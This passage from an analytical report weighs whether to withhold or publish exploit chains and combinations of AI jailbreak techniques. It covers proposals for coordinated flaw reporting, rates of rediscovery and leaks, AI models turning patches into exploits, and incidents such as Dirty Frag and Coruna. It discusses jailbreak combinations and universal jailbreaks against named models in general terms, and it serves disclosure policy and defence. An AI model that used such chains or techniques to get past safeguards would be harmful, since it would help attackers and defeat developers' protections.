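Three related proposals would make it easier to reach several developers at once. Longpre and Appel summarise the earliest, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper calls for a standard flaw report and a *safe harbour*, a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to everyone who could help fix the flaw, set the publication date for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

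For the three-vendor chain, such a center could replace the separate deadlines with one plan. The standard report would also state how often a flaw produces the unwanted result, which most published accounts of chains leave out. A vendor could then see whether its link works nearly every time or almost never. Safe harbour would make it less risky to test a jailbreak on a second company's model, but only if that company had also promised it.

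Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe how such a center could route reports by subscription. Meta could ask for every report that mentions one of its models, and a government agency for every report about cybersecurity. This would work well for flaws in known products, but less well for a jailbreak combination that the finder has tried on only one model, because the report would have no label to route it to the makers of other models.

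In 2026, Longpre and colleagues turned part of the proposal into an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 of the systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Almost none had a field for whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. The second or third developer to hear of a chain would urgently need to know this.

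A FLARE-AI user answers a few questions, fills in at least six fields and chooses who should receive the report. The tool can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases in a machine-readable format. By default, it keeps no copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it also sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, which would give a multi-vendor chain an experienced coordinator from the start.

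A single report suits a jailbreak that affects five models in the same way. With the office assistant's chain, each of the three companies would learn from it how to exploit the others' unrepaired flaws, unless the finder wrote separate versions. Longpre and colleagues recognise that gathering flaw reports in one place would attract attackers. Not storing them centrally reduces that risk, but every recipient still has a copy. No one has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions with real flaws they had found, which tests whether the form is usable.

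Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow the finder to describe her work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. She could also tell governments and any other developer whose models the jailbreak affects. These changes need no new institution. Anthropic's cyber programme already lets finders tell other developers, which is the most important of these changes for a shared jailbreak.

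The longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies simultaneously. It would set a limited embargo, help developers share data for training their filters, and afterwards help the finder publish. It would also report how long each developer took to fix its models. The clearinghouse would help most with jailbreaks that work on several models, because no developer could learn of one early and leave the others exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an information-sharing agreement, but a company outside the Forum might not hear of a flaw through it.

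The clearinghouse would rely on developers joining voluntarily, and some have reasons not to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' concern that a written record of a risk could help prove negligence in court, which gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered. The clearinghouse would also depend on participating developers for its bounties, so it would need protection from them while it grades their flaws. And it would spread sensitive details to many recipients, which Project Zero avoids because of leaks and delays.

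The end of the embargo would be the hardest date to set. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for "reasonable time to fix" but give no number of days. In ordinary software, the coordinator can usually check whether a patch removes the flaw. With a jailbreak combination, one developer's model might now resist it 99% of the time and another's 80%, while a third developer has not replied. Someone would then have to decide whether the combination is fixed, and none of the three proposals sets a threshold.

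## How long does withholding a chain keep it from attackers?

A chain that its finder keeps private can still reach attackers in three ways. Somebody else may find the same flaws (rediscovery). Somebody who knows the chain may pass it on, sell it or have it stolen (leakage). Or the maker may release a patch, and an attacker may compare the software before and after to work out which flaw it fixed. Attackers can still use that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

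### Two estimates from 2017

The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 *zero-day* flaws, meaning flaws that the public and the software's maker don't know about, and the exploits for them. The flaws dated from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still secret when Federal Times (2017) reported the results. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter of the exploits survived for a decade or longer, and another quarter survived for less than 18 months. Severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones. In slides for a conference talk, Herr, Ablon and colleagues give RAND's rediscovery rate as 5.7% a year.

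Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates. More than one party had discovered 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws they studied. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android, and over 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the original disclosure. These figures are from the October 2017 revision, which came after Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the July version.

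The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. RAND began with one private firm's exploits and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Herr and his co-authors looked for several people reporting the same flaw, which is more likely in popular software that many researchers examine. A firm that deals in exploits would presumably also prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. RAND's 5.7% is also an annual rate, while the 12.7% is a share of all the flaws in a set of records covering several years, so neither converts easily into the other.

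Ablon, who led the RAND study, warned that its results apply only to similar collections of flaws. Neither method would detect a second finder who told nobody, so both probably undercount attackers. Both studies also predate the use of language models to search for flaws.

### A chain can outlast its links

Attackers need every link to use a chain, and finding three flaws usually takes longer than finding one. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance per year (an invented rate) of finding each link in a three-link chain, and that finding one link doesn't help them find the others. After *t* years, the chance that they know a given link is 1 − 0.8ᵗ, and the chance that they know all three is (1 − 0.8ᵗ)³.

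| Years of secrecy | Attackers know one particular link | Attackers know at least one link | Attackers know all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 49% | 87% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 96% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% | 71% |

A particular link has an even chance of staying secret for about 3 years, and the whole chain has an even chance of staying secret for about 7. The actual time for the chain could be longer, because three attackers who each know one link may never meet. An honest researcher may also rediscover a link and report it, and fixing that link could break the chain before any attacker completes it.

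Substitute links undo this advantage. Suppose any of three flaws would work for each step. Attackers then have an even chance of completing a chain within about 2.4 years, which is less time than they would need to find one particular link. The original chain may still be secret by then, but the secrecy no longer protects anyone, because attackers can do the same damage with different flaws.

Faster searching also raises attackers' chance of finding a chain by a larger factor than their chance of finding a single flaw, at least in the short run. If better tools tripled the chance of finding each link within a year, from 20% to 60%, the chance of finding all three would rise 27-fold, from 0.8% to about 22%.

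### Eleven reports of one flaw

Searching for flaws seems to have become faster. In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online shop without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Anand blames language models for leading unrelated people to the same flaws. He quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of near-identical ones within days of an AI-assisted discovery. Anand also asks how many other people found the flaw and didn't report it.

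This anecdote about one flaw at an unnamed company is a reason to distrust the old rates, but it isn't enough to estimate a new one. The flaw was easy to exploit, so it might have drawn several reports in 2017 too, and nobody has shown that all eleven people used AI. The contrast with RAND's 5.7% a year is very large, but the flaws RAND studied were ones that a specialist firm had thought worth turning into exploits, and a free-shopping bug is not very comparable to those.

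### From patch to exploit in hours

Anand's second story is about React, a widely used tool for building websites. After its developers released several security patches, he used a language model to turn one into a working exploit in 30 minutes. This is also a single case, and a fairly mild one. The exploit could only make a test application on his own machine stop working, and the developers had published an explanation of the fixes.

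Anthropic has measured the same thing more systematically. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave the company's models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and exploits for eight of the flaws in roughly 12 hours. The researchers then tried 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Mythos Preview built eight chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000.

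These times are far shorter than the older ones. RAND found a median of 22 days to build an exploit from a known flaw. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the relevant patch, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant took attackers a month or more.

Anthropic sells these models, and it switched off their safeguards for the test. The Firefox exploits worked against the engine alone, so an attacker would have needed at least one more link to get out of a real browser. Ten of the Firefox patches and 13 of the Windows ones produced no complete exploit. Opus 4.8, a model available to the public, produced two complete exploits on Firefox and none on Windows. Delivering an attack and avoiding detection also take time, which the test didn't measure.

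Even so, a patch now gives defenders much less of a head start. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' machines, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a repair before users can install it. For the patches in the test, the median gap between the repair appearing in the code and users being able to install it was 19 days.

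### The Dirty Frag embargo

A Linux chain called Dirty Frag became public during such a gap. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws that together let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, neither flaw alone is enough for a reliable attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Kim reports the flaws privately |
| May 5 | Date on the public repair for one of them |
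| May 7 | Kim agrees a five-day embargo with the distributions, the projects and companies that package Linux for users |
| May 7, within hours | Somebody else publishes an exploit for the flaw with the public repair |
| May 7, later | After consulting the maintainers, Kim publishes the whole chain with a working exploit |

The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to independent discovery, but SiCk (2026) says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he built one of the circulating exploits from the public repair. Another researcher had pointed out that the repair looked related to Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed the week before. SiCk says he had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and didn't know its date. If he is right, he needed two days at most, and the embargo covered a flaw that anyone could already have worked out from public code. James (2026), replying to him from the Gentoo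 distribution, thought the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

The other flaw had no public fix, and nobody else is known to have published it. It became public because the broken embargo left little reason to withhold the rest of the chain. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported on May 8 that the Linux kernel still had no patch for it. Despite the theoretical advantage of chains, this one therefore stayed secret only as long as the first of its flaws to become public.

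The links weren't independent either, because Dirty Frag and Copy Fail exploit the same underlying design flaw. Theori, the firm that found Copy Fail with its own AI tools, said at the time that it had found more flaws in the same area and was keeping them private. Once Copy Fail was public, others knew to look for related flaws there. Solar Designer (2026) passed on an analysis in which Kim says the repair accidentally opened up another flaw.

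Microsoft (2026) described limited activity that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. The Decoder overstated this by reporting that Microsoft confirmed active exploitation within 24 hours.

### Chains built with AI models

Two announcements in October 2026 relate more directly to how long it takes to find a whole chain. XBOW, a security company, used a public OpenAI model to build a chain against Chrome that ran code on a Windows computer when the user just loaded a page. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had built five chains in major software. The table is based on two 2026 articles from The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* and *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows*.

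| | XBOW | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | An internal research model |
| Result | One chain of three flaws in Chrome | Five chains, in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux |
| Human help | Researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the results and decided which flaws to join | "Initial prompting" and "little human involvement", with no breakdown |
| Fixes | All three flaws, with the two dated fixes on August 25 and September 3 | Windows in April, Safari on June 29, Linux on October 15, Chrome on October 20; no public record for Android |
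| Date of the report | October 14 | October 28 |

XBOW's chain took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, by the company's count. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built it with a group of AI agents. He estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models. This comparison overstates the model's speedup, because XBOW had been working towards such a chain since January and its first one took two months. An attacker without that experience would need longer than six days. But $40,000 is small compared with the $250,000 that XBOW earned for the chain from Google's reward programme.

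XBOW's work also illustrates rediscovery and substitution. Google already knew about one flaw in a version of the chain. XBOW had built the exploit from interchangeable parts, so it replaced the flaw with a backup. Keeping the original version secret would have delayed a team like this very little.

Anthropic's claims are harder to assess. Google and Apple credit the company and Claude for particular fixes, but outsiders can't tell how much of each chain the model built alone. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, gives no cost. She reports that vendors have fixed several of the flaws, whereas The Hacker News reports that they have fixed all of them. Both describe the Windows case as a single flaw that can crash a machine, so it may not strictly be a chain.

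The number of individual flaws may matter more than the five chains. Anthropic says Google fixed 62 of the Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported. According to Kumari, 21 of them could compromise the part of the browser that displays a page, and 13 could let an attacker break out of the browser's protective sandbox. If every flaw of one type worked with every flaw of the other, there would be 273 possible pairs. Many wouldn't work together in practice, but with so many potential substitutes, keeping any one pair secret would have done little to protect Chrome's users before the flaws were fixed.

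XBOW and Anthropic reported their findings to the makers. Attackers have similar tools, though probably not the unreleased model. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen criminals and state-backed groups adopt systems in which several AI agents cooperate.

### When the whole chain leaks

If a withheld chain of three flaws leaks, attackers get all three at once and learn how they fit together. They no longer need the years they would have spent rediscovering the flaws themselves.

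In February 2025, Google's threat researchers captured parts of a chain that a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using against iPhones. By mid-year, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same software on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By late 2025, criminals based in China were using it on a large network of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites to steal from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone. One of them deployed a test version by mistake, which let researchers recover the complete kit and its internal name, Coruna.

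Coruna contained 23 exploits in five complete chains that covered iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Google and the security company iVerify published their findings on March 3, 2026. iVerify estimated that the criminal campaign alone may have compromised at least 42,000 iPhones. How the kit passed from one group to the next is still unknown.

The iPhone exploit kit Coruna was still dangerous long after some of its flaws became known. Apple had fixed one of them in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use. Fully updated phones were safe, but criminals could still profit from attacking people with older versions of iOS. Because the kit was complete and well documented, they could use it without being able to find the flaws or build the chains themselves.

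The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the chain. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking it. With 10 holders, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 18%, and with 50 it is about 64%. These figures are invented, but even the lower one is far above the 0.8% chance of rediscovering the whole chain in the earlier example. Insiders can also steal exploits. In February 2026, a US court sentenced Peter Williams, a former manager at a company that develops exploits for governments, to more than seven years in prison. He had stolen eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for $1.3 million. Which exploits he sold is not public.

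### Do jailbreak combinations stay secret as long?

None of these measurements covers combinations of jailbreak techniques, so any estimate for them is an inference from how they work.

Working backwards from a patch should be much harder for models such as Claude and GPT, which run on their developers' servers, because an attacker can't compare the old version with the new one. He can see only that a request that worked last week now fails, and he would have to know the jailbreak already to notice. The same is true of flaws in cloud products such as Copilot, but not of those in open-source assistants such as Cline. With a model that anyone can download, an attacker could compare two versions, but he could also keep using the old one, on which the jailbreak still works.

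How soon attackers rediscover a chain or find a substitute depends heavily on the model, because some models have far more substitutes than others. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were so common in FAR.AI's random search that keeping one secret would barely slow down an attacker with a similar toolkit. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a combination that worked on either model would probably be worth keeping secret for longer.

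Chance slows rediscovery a little, because a working combination can fail when someone tests it. Software exploits can fail at random too, but someone testing one can usually see how far it got, while a failed jailbreak may show only a refusal. If a combination works one time in ten, someone who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only failures, and may well discard it. This mostly protects unreliable combinations, which are also the least useful to attackers. A combination that works 75% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in a thousand.

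A software exploit chain has to stay secret only until nearly everyone has installed the patches, after which it is mostly harmless. Jailbreak combinations have no lasting fix, so it is hard to name a date after which secrecy no longer matters. A reworded version may still work, and a later model may be more vulnerable than the one before. However, some combinations stop working when a new model replaces the old one, as apparently happened in biology with Grok 4.5.

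Leaks are probably a greater danger for jailbreaks than for software chains, because a jailbreak may be a page of text that a recipient can copy into a message or partly remember, while Coruna was large, complicated software. But the use of a jailbreak is harder to hide. The criminals who had Coruna ran it on their victims' phones, where Apple couldn't see it. Anyone who uses a secret jailbreak on a hosted model has to send it to the developer each time, so the developer may find it in its own records before anybody reports it.

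## Does publishing a complete chain help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing an exploit chain gives attackers and defenders the same information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge who gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or can't use it, while defenders gain little if they already had it, if no good defence exists, or if spreading the defence would take too many resources.

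### What a complete chain adds to its parts

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Working exploit code extends the zone to people with very little skill, because they only have to run it.

A complete chain can therefore help attackers even if every part of it is already public. FAR.AI's jailbreak techniques were mostly public, yet its random search tried about 56 combinations for each universal jailbreak it found on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while its expert tried about two. Someone who reads a working combination only has to try that one. Publishing it would save an expert almost no work, but it would give a beginner the results of the expert's judgment.

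Even when every technique in a chain is public, publishing the complete chain can help attackers substantially if working combinations are rare. If only 100 of 100 million combinations worked, a random search would need about a million tries on average. A skilled attacker would need far fewer, but publication helps less skilled attackers more. Some people argue that public techniques leave nothing to protect, since anyone can read the same papers and try them. This is roughly right for a weakly defended model such as Grok 4.5, where a published combination would save an attacker with a similar toolkit about $58.

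A related argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon publish the chain anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision, because every researcher could use it as an excuse. They suggest asking instead what the whole field should do. Their approach makes sense when most finders could be persuaded to wait, but not when attackers already have the chain, because withholding it would no longer keep it from them.

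Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. If these reports are right, its members may well be in the Goldilocks zone: they have a strong motive to use a working combination, but nobody like FAR.AI's tester to find one.

### The US rule on compilations

US secrecy rules already cover harmless items that become sensitive in combination. Under section 1.7(e) of President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the order's usual standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. For example, a delivery timetable, a staff rota and a street map might each be harmless, but together they could show when a weapons shipment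 is unguarded.

The condition about the separate items is a useful test for exploit chains. Anyone who saw the office assistant's three flaws listed for the same product would soon connect them, so publishing the chain as well would add little. FAR.AI's 67 techniques don't show which combinations work, so a working combination could meet the condition by revealing something the separate techniques don't.

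It would also have to meet the order's other standards. Officials must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A company that withheld a chain on the same terms would have to explain who could do what with it, rather than just say that the details seem sensitive.

The order is only a partial precedent, however. It covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it gives a company no power over an independent researcher. The government's acceptance of the argument from compilation also doesn't prove that the argument is right, because governments often have their own reasons to like rules that let them keep more secrets.

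### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin changed H5N1 bird flu, or a hybrid containing part of it, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people.

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions without the methods that would let others repeat the work. The board had never asked for this before. The case resembled a compilation, because scientists had reportedly seen each of the genetic changes in Fouchier's virus separately in nature. The new and worrying finding was that this combination of them was enough.

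The recommendation soon proved hard to carry out. Public health laboratories wanted the details to watch for the same changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them or keeping them confidential. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay.

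At the end of March, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its position. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Its members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many had assumed. They also gave more weight to the benefits for surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required him to get an export licence.

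The attempt to withhold the methods therefore delayed their publication by about six months. It also gave people time to discuss the risks, and flu researchers stopped this kind of experiment for about a year. No known attack has used the papers, but that doesn't show that publication was safe. Such attacks are so rare that we would probably know of none even if the papers had raised the risk considerably. The more useful lesson for someone with a dangerous exploit chain is that withholding the method from the public works much better if there is already a trusted way to give it to defenders.

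### Schneier's case for publishing

The argument for full disclosure in computer security starts with how vendors behaved without it. In 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called publishing vulnerability details "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept them private. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) describes this view as part of a Microsoft campaign to restrict such information.

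Bruce Schneier, who later co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, defended full disclosure in his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He says researchers at first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced flaws without giving details, and vendors dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Vendors began routinely fixing flaws only after researchers published the full details.

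Schneier argues that a software flaw mostly harms users, so its maker has little financial reason to fix it. He says publishing the flaw embarrasses the maker, and a quick patch is then the best way to limit the bad press.

But publication may be unnecessary if the threat of it is enough to make vendors act. In August 2006, Schneier wrote that only full disclosure forces vendors to act, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) objected that the pressure comes from the threat of disclosure. Schneier largely accepted this in his 2007 essay, where he considered it a good idea to give vendors a head start, provided researchers can still publish if a vendor does nothing.

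A researcher can withhold a chain for months without losing much leverage over an AI company if the company knows that she may publish later. A non-disclosure agreement with no end date removes the threat of publication, and with it most of the pressure that coordinated disclosure depends on.

The cases described earlier support both sides. Cline ignored a researcher for 39 days and removed its vulnerable agent the day he published, much as Schneier would predict. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day without publicity, though it had invited the testers and knew a government body was watching.

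According to *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (smcalearney, 2007), the security expert Marcus Ranum called disclosure a marketing ploy that had fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits". Security companies do gain customers by publishing impressive attacks. But such reports can still lead to repairs, so Ranum's criticism is a better reason to check their claims than to suppress them.

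### How much detail do defenders need?

Defenders also use published details to test their own systems. A company that runs an office assistant may want to check whether the chain works with its settings, and the maker of a similar product may want to try it there. A working demonstration lets them test whether the chain succeeds before and after a repair. Without one, they may conclude too easily that they are safe.

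Most users need much less than a complete chain. An advisory can tell them which versions are affected, what an attacker could do, which permission to switch off and where to get the fix. An administrator could act on all of that without seeing the malicious email. The Copilot fix required no action from customers, so a working demonstration wouldn't have helped them protect themselves.

The maker, and other companies whose products have the same weakness, may need the complete chain to test their fixes. If there are only a few, the finder can share it with them privately. This is harder with open-source software that thousands of small organisations have modified, because the finder may not know who they are. Publishing the chain can reach organisations that the finder can't identify.

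An advisory without a demonstration may also be hard to believe. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) quotes an essay about two researchers who showed a video of themselves taking control of an Apple laptop in under a minute. He describes this as disclosing a flaw "without really disclosing it". Viewers couldn't verify the attack themselves, and such doubts let vendors call earlier reports theoretical. An independent tester could confirm the result without publishing the method, if people trust the tester.

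Schneier's other complaint is that secrecy hides negligence. If companies conceal serious flaws, customers can't compare products or judge their own risk, and the public can't hold anyone responsible. This is a strong reason to disclose that a chain existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it, but a much weaker reason to publish the prompts or code, which most customers couldn't evaluate. Some details may still be necessary when the company and the finder disagree about severity, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed.

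### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

Schneier's history is plausible, but it is one person's account. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested the claim with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws. It compared how soon vendors released patches for public and non-public flaws.

On any given day, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. If a vendor had a 2% chance per day of patching a secret flaw, it would have an even chance of releasing the patch within about five weeks. If the daily chance were 2.4 times as high, it would have an even chance within about two weeks. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought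 patches forward by almost 29 days.

Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. The earlier paper suggests that CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them. So while the details are still private, a good coordinator may provide some of the benefit that people attribute to publicity.

The main difficulty with such studies is that researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, before any adjustment, public flaws took longer to fix than private ones. It suggests that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first.

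After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix, or 63% longer in a revised model. The blogger seems to have read the first model backwards. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the main coefficient for private reports is positive. For a flaw of average severity, the printed results imply that private reports led to faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times. The reanalysis is informal and doesn't overturn the published study, but it doesn't independently support the study's result either.

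### Does disclosure bring more attacks?

In another study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) observed attackers using 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users that exist to attract and record attacks. They recorded the traffic during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and checked it for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. They found attempts to exploit only 44 of those flaws.

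The study compares flaws that were secret, published without a patch, or patched. Its estimates vary a great deal with the method.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw, in attacks per computer per day | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes in average attacks | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Comparing each flaw with itself at different stages | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
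| Allowing for time since publication and patching | A sharp rise, then a gradual decline | About 31 fewer |

The first row also appears to contain a sign error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two of the periods, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the estimated effect of publishing from 0.74 to about 0.25 and almost eliminates the benefit of patching. The figure of 31 in the last row is also hard to believe, because published flaws attracted an average of only 0.45 attacks a day.

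All the methods suggest that publishing brings more attacks, but none gives a reliable estimate of how many more. Attackers also tried some flaws that were still secret, so secrecy was not complete protection. Patches seem to have helped attackers too. The average time to the first attack was 40 days when a flaw became public without a patch and 16 days when a patch came with it. Honeypots can't show attacks aimed at particular organisations, and those attacks are more likely to involve a carefully built chain.

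A later study with much more data, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws disclosed in full with those disclosed in a more limited way. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's summary for LSE. Bhattacharya, who also summarized the study, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007 and says the firms were clients of a company that managed their security.

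Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and increased the number of firms affected, but the total volume of attacks stayed about the same. Damage could still increase, because early attacks are more likely to reach firms that haven't installed a fix. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, possibly because attackers prefer periods when defenders are busy. This result is worrying now that AI tools find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them.

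The study counted attempts, not successful break-ins or losses, and researchers again chose how to disclose each flaw. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008), an earlier paper based on the same number of alerts from the same years, found evidence that paying researchers for flaws through a market can work. It measured this by whether, how quickly and how often attackers exploited the flaws.

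The studies give moderate support to both sides. Publicity probably made vendors work faster, and it probably let attackers start sooner. All the data are about ordinary software from before 2008, when turning a patch into an exploit usually took much longer than it does now. None of the studies measured complete chains separately, so they don't show how much worse it is to publish three connected flaws than to publish one.

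### Why the answer depends on the flaw

AI researchers have often borrowed arguments about publication from software security. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model because people might use it to produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial secrecy was futile. Other researchers argued that defenders needed such models to study the danger.

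Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software because software is easy to repair. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other fields don't have that advantage. In 2003, a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy except replacing the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

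The table applies their reasoning to four cases. In the top row, a fix exists and reaches users, while in the bottom row there is no lasting fix.

| | Limited harm | Mass-casualty harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixable** | The Copilot chain after Microsoft repaired it: publication teaches defenders a lot and helps attackers little | A chain in the control software of chemical plants: publication may help, but only after nearly every plant has installed the fix |
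| **Not fixable** | The master-key weakness: publication helps thieves at once, while owners face a costly replacement | A jailbreak that keeps producing reliable help with a biological weapon: publication helps attackers, and most defenders can't use the details |

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the size of the potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure in either direction, so it doesn't decide whether attackers or defenders gain more. Suppose a secret chain has a 4% chance of causing an attack within a year, and publishing it would add 2 percentage points because more attackers could use it but remove 3 because people would repair their systems. The chance would fall to 3%. On average, publication would save $10,000 if an attack would cost $1 million, or 100 lives if it would kill 10,000 people.

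If nobody can fix the flaw, the 3-point reduction disappears and the chance of an attack rises to 6%. Publication then causes an average loss of $20,000 or 200 lives. In both examples, the result depends on whether defenders can act on the information.

But nobody knows these probabilities accurately, and mistakes matter more when the harm is very large. If a company underestimates the danger of a chain that steals emails, it can respond to the first thefts and be more careful next time. A successful weapons attack may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Withholding a method also leaves the option of publishing it later, while publication can't be undone. These are good reasons to require stronger evidence before publishing a method that might be used to kill many people, even when the benefits seem slightly larger than the risks.

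Publication is also less valuable when a flaw can't be fixed, because knowledge of an attack is useful for defence only if it reveals something that defenders can change. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from nuclear research, where a design for enriching uranium helps somebody make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

Jailbreak chains fall somewhere between the two rows. The developer of a hosted model can install a new filter for every user at once, which is easier than replacing locks, but the fix may not last. The developer's safety team can use the details to test the fix and train filters on similar examples, but only a few such teams exist. If a finder can reach all of them privately, publishing the complete chain gives it to many potential attackers and few additional defenders who can act on it.

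When anyone can download a model, its developer can't force users to install a safer version. Reporting a jailbreak privately may lead to better protection in the next model, but it does little about existing copies. Publication could warn people not to rely on the model's safeguards. That warning needs to cover how badly the safeguards fail and on which subjects, but it doesn't need to include the combination of techniques that defeats them.

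### Does confidentiality protect the public or the developer?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements researchers sign with AI companies protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A developer that advertises its model's strong performance in outside tests has an obvious reason to hide a successful universal jailbreak. These agreements have no end date and can cover jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

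Those terms are consistent with the accusation but don't prove it. A company may reasonably worry that publishing a resolved jailbreak will help someone find a version that still works. The answers a weapons jailbreak produces may also be dangerous even after the jailbreak is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm.

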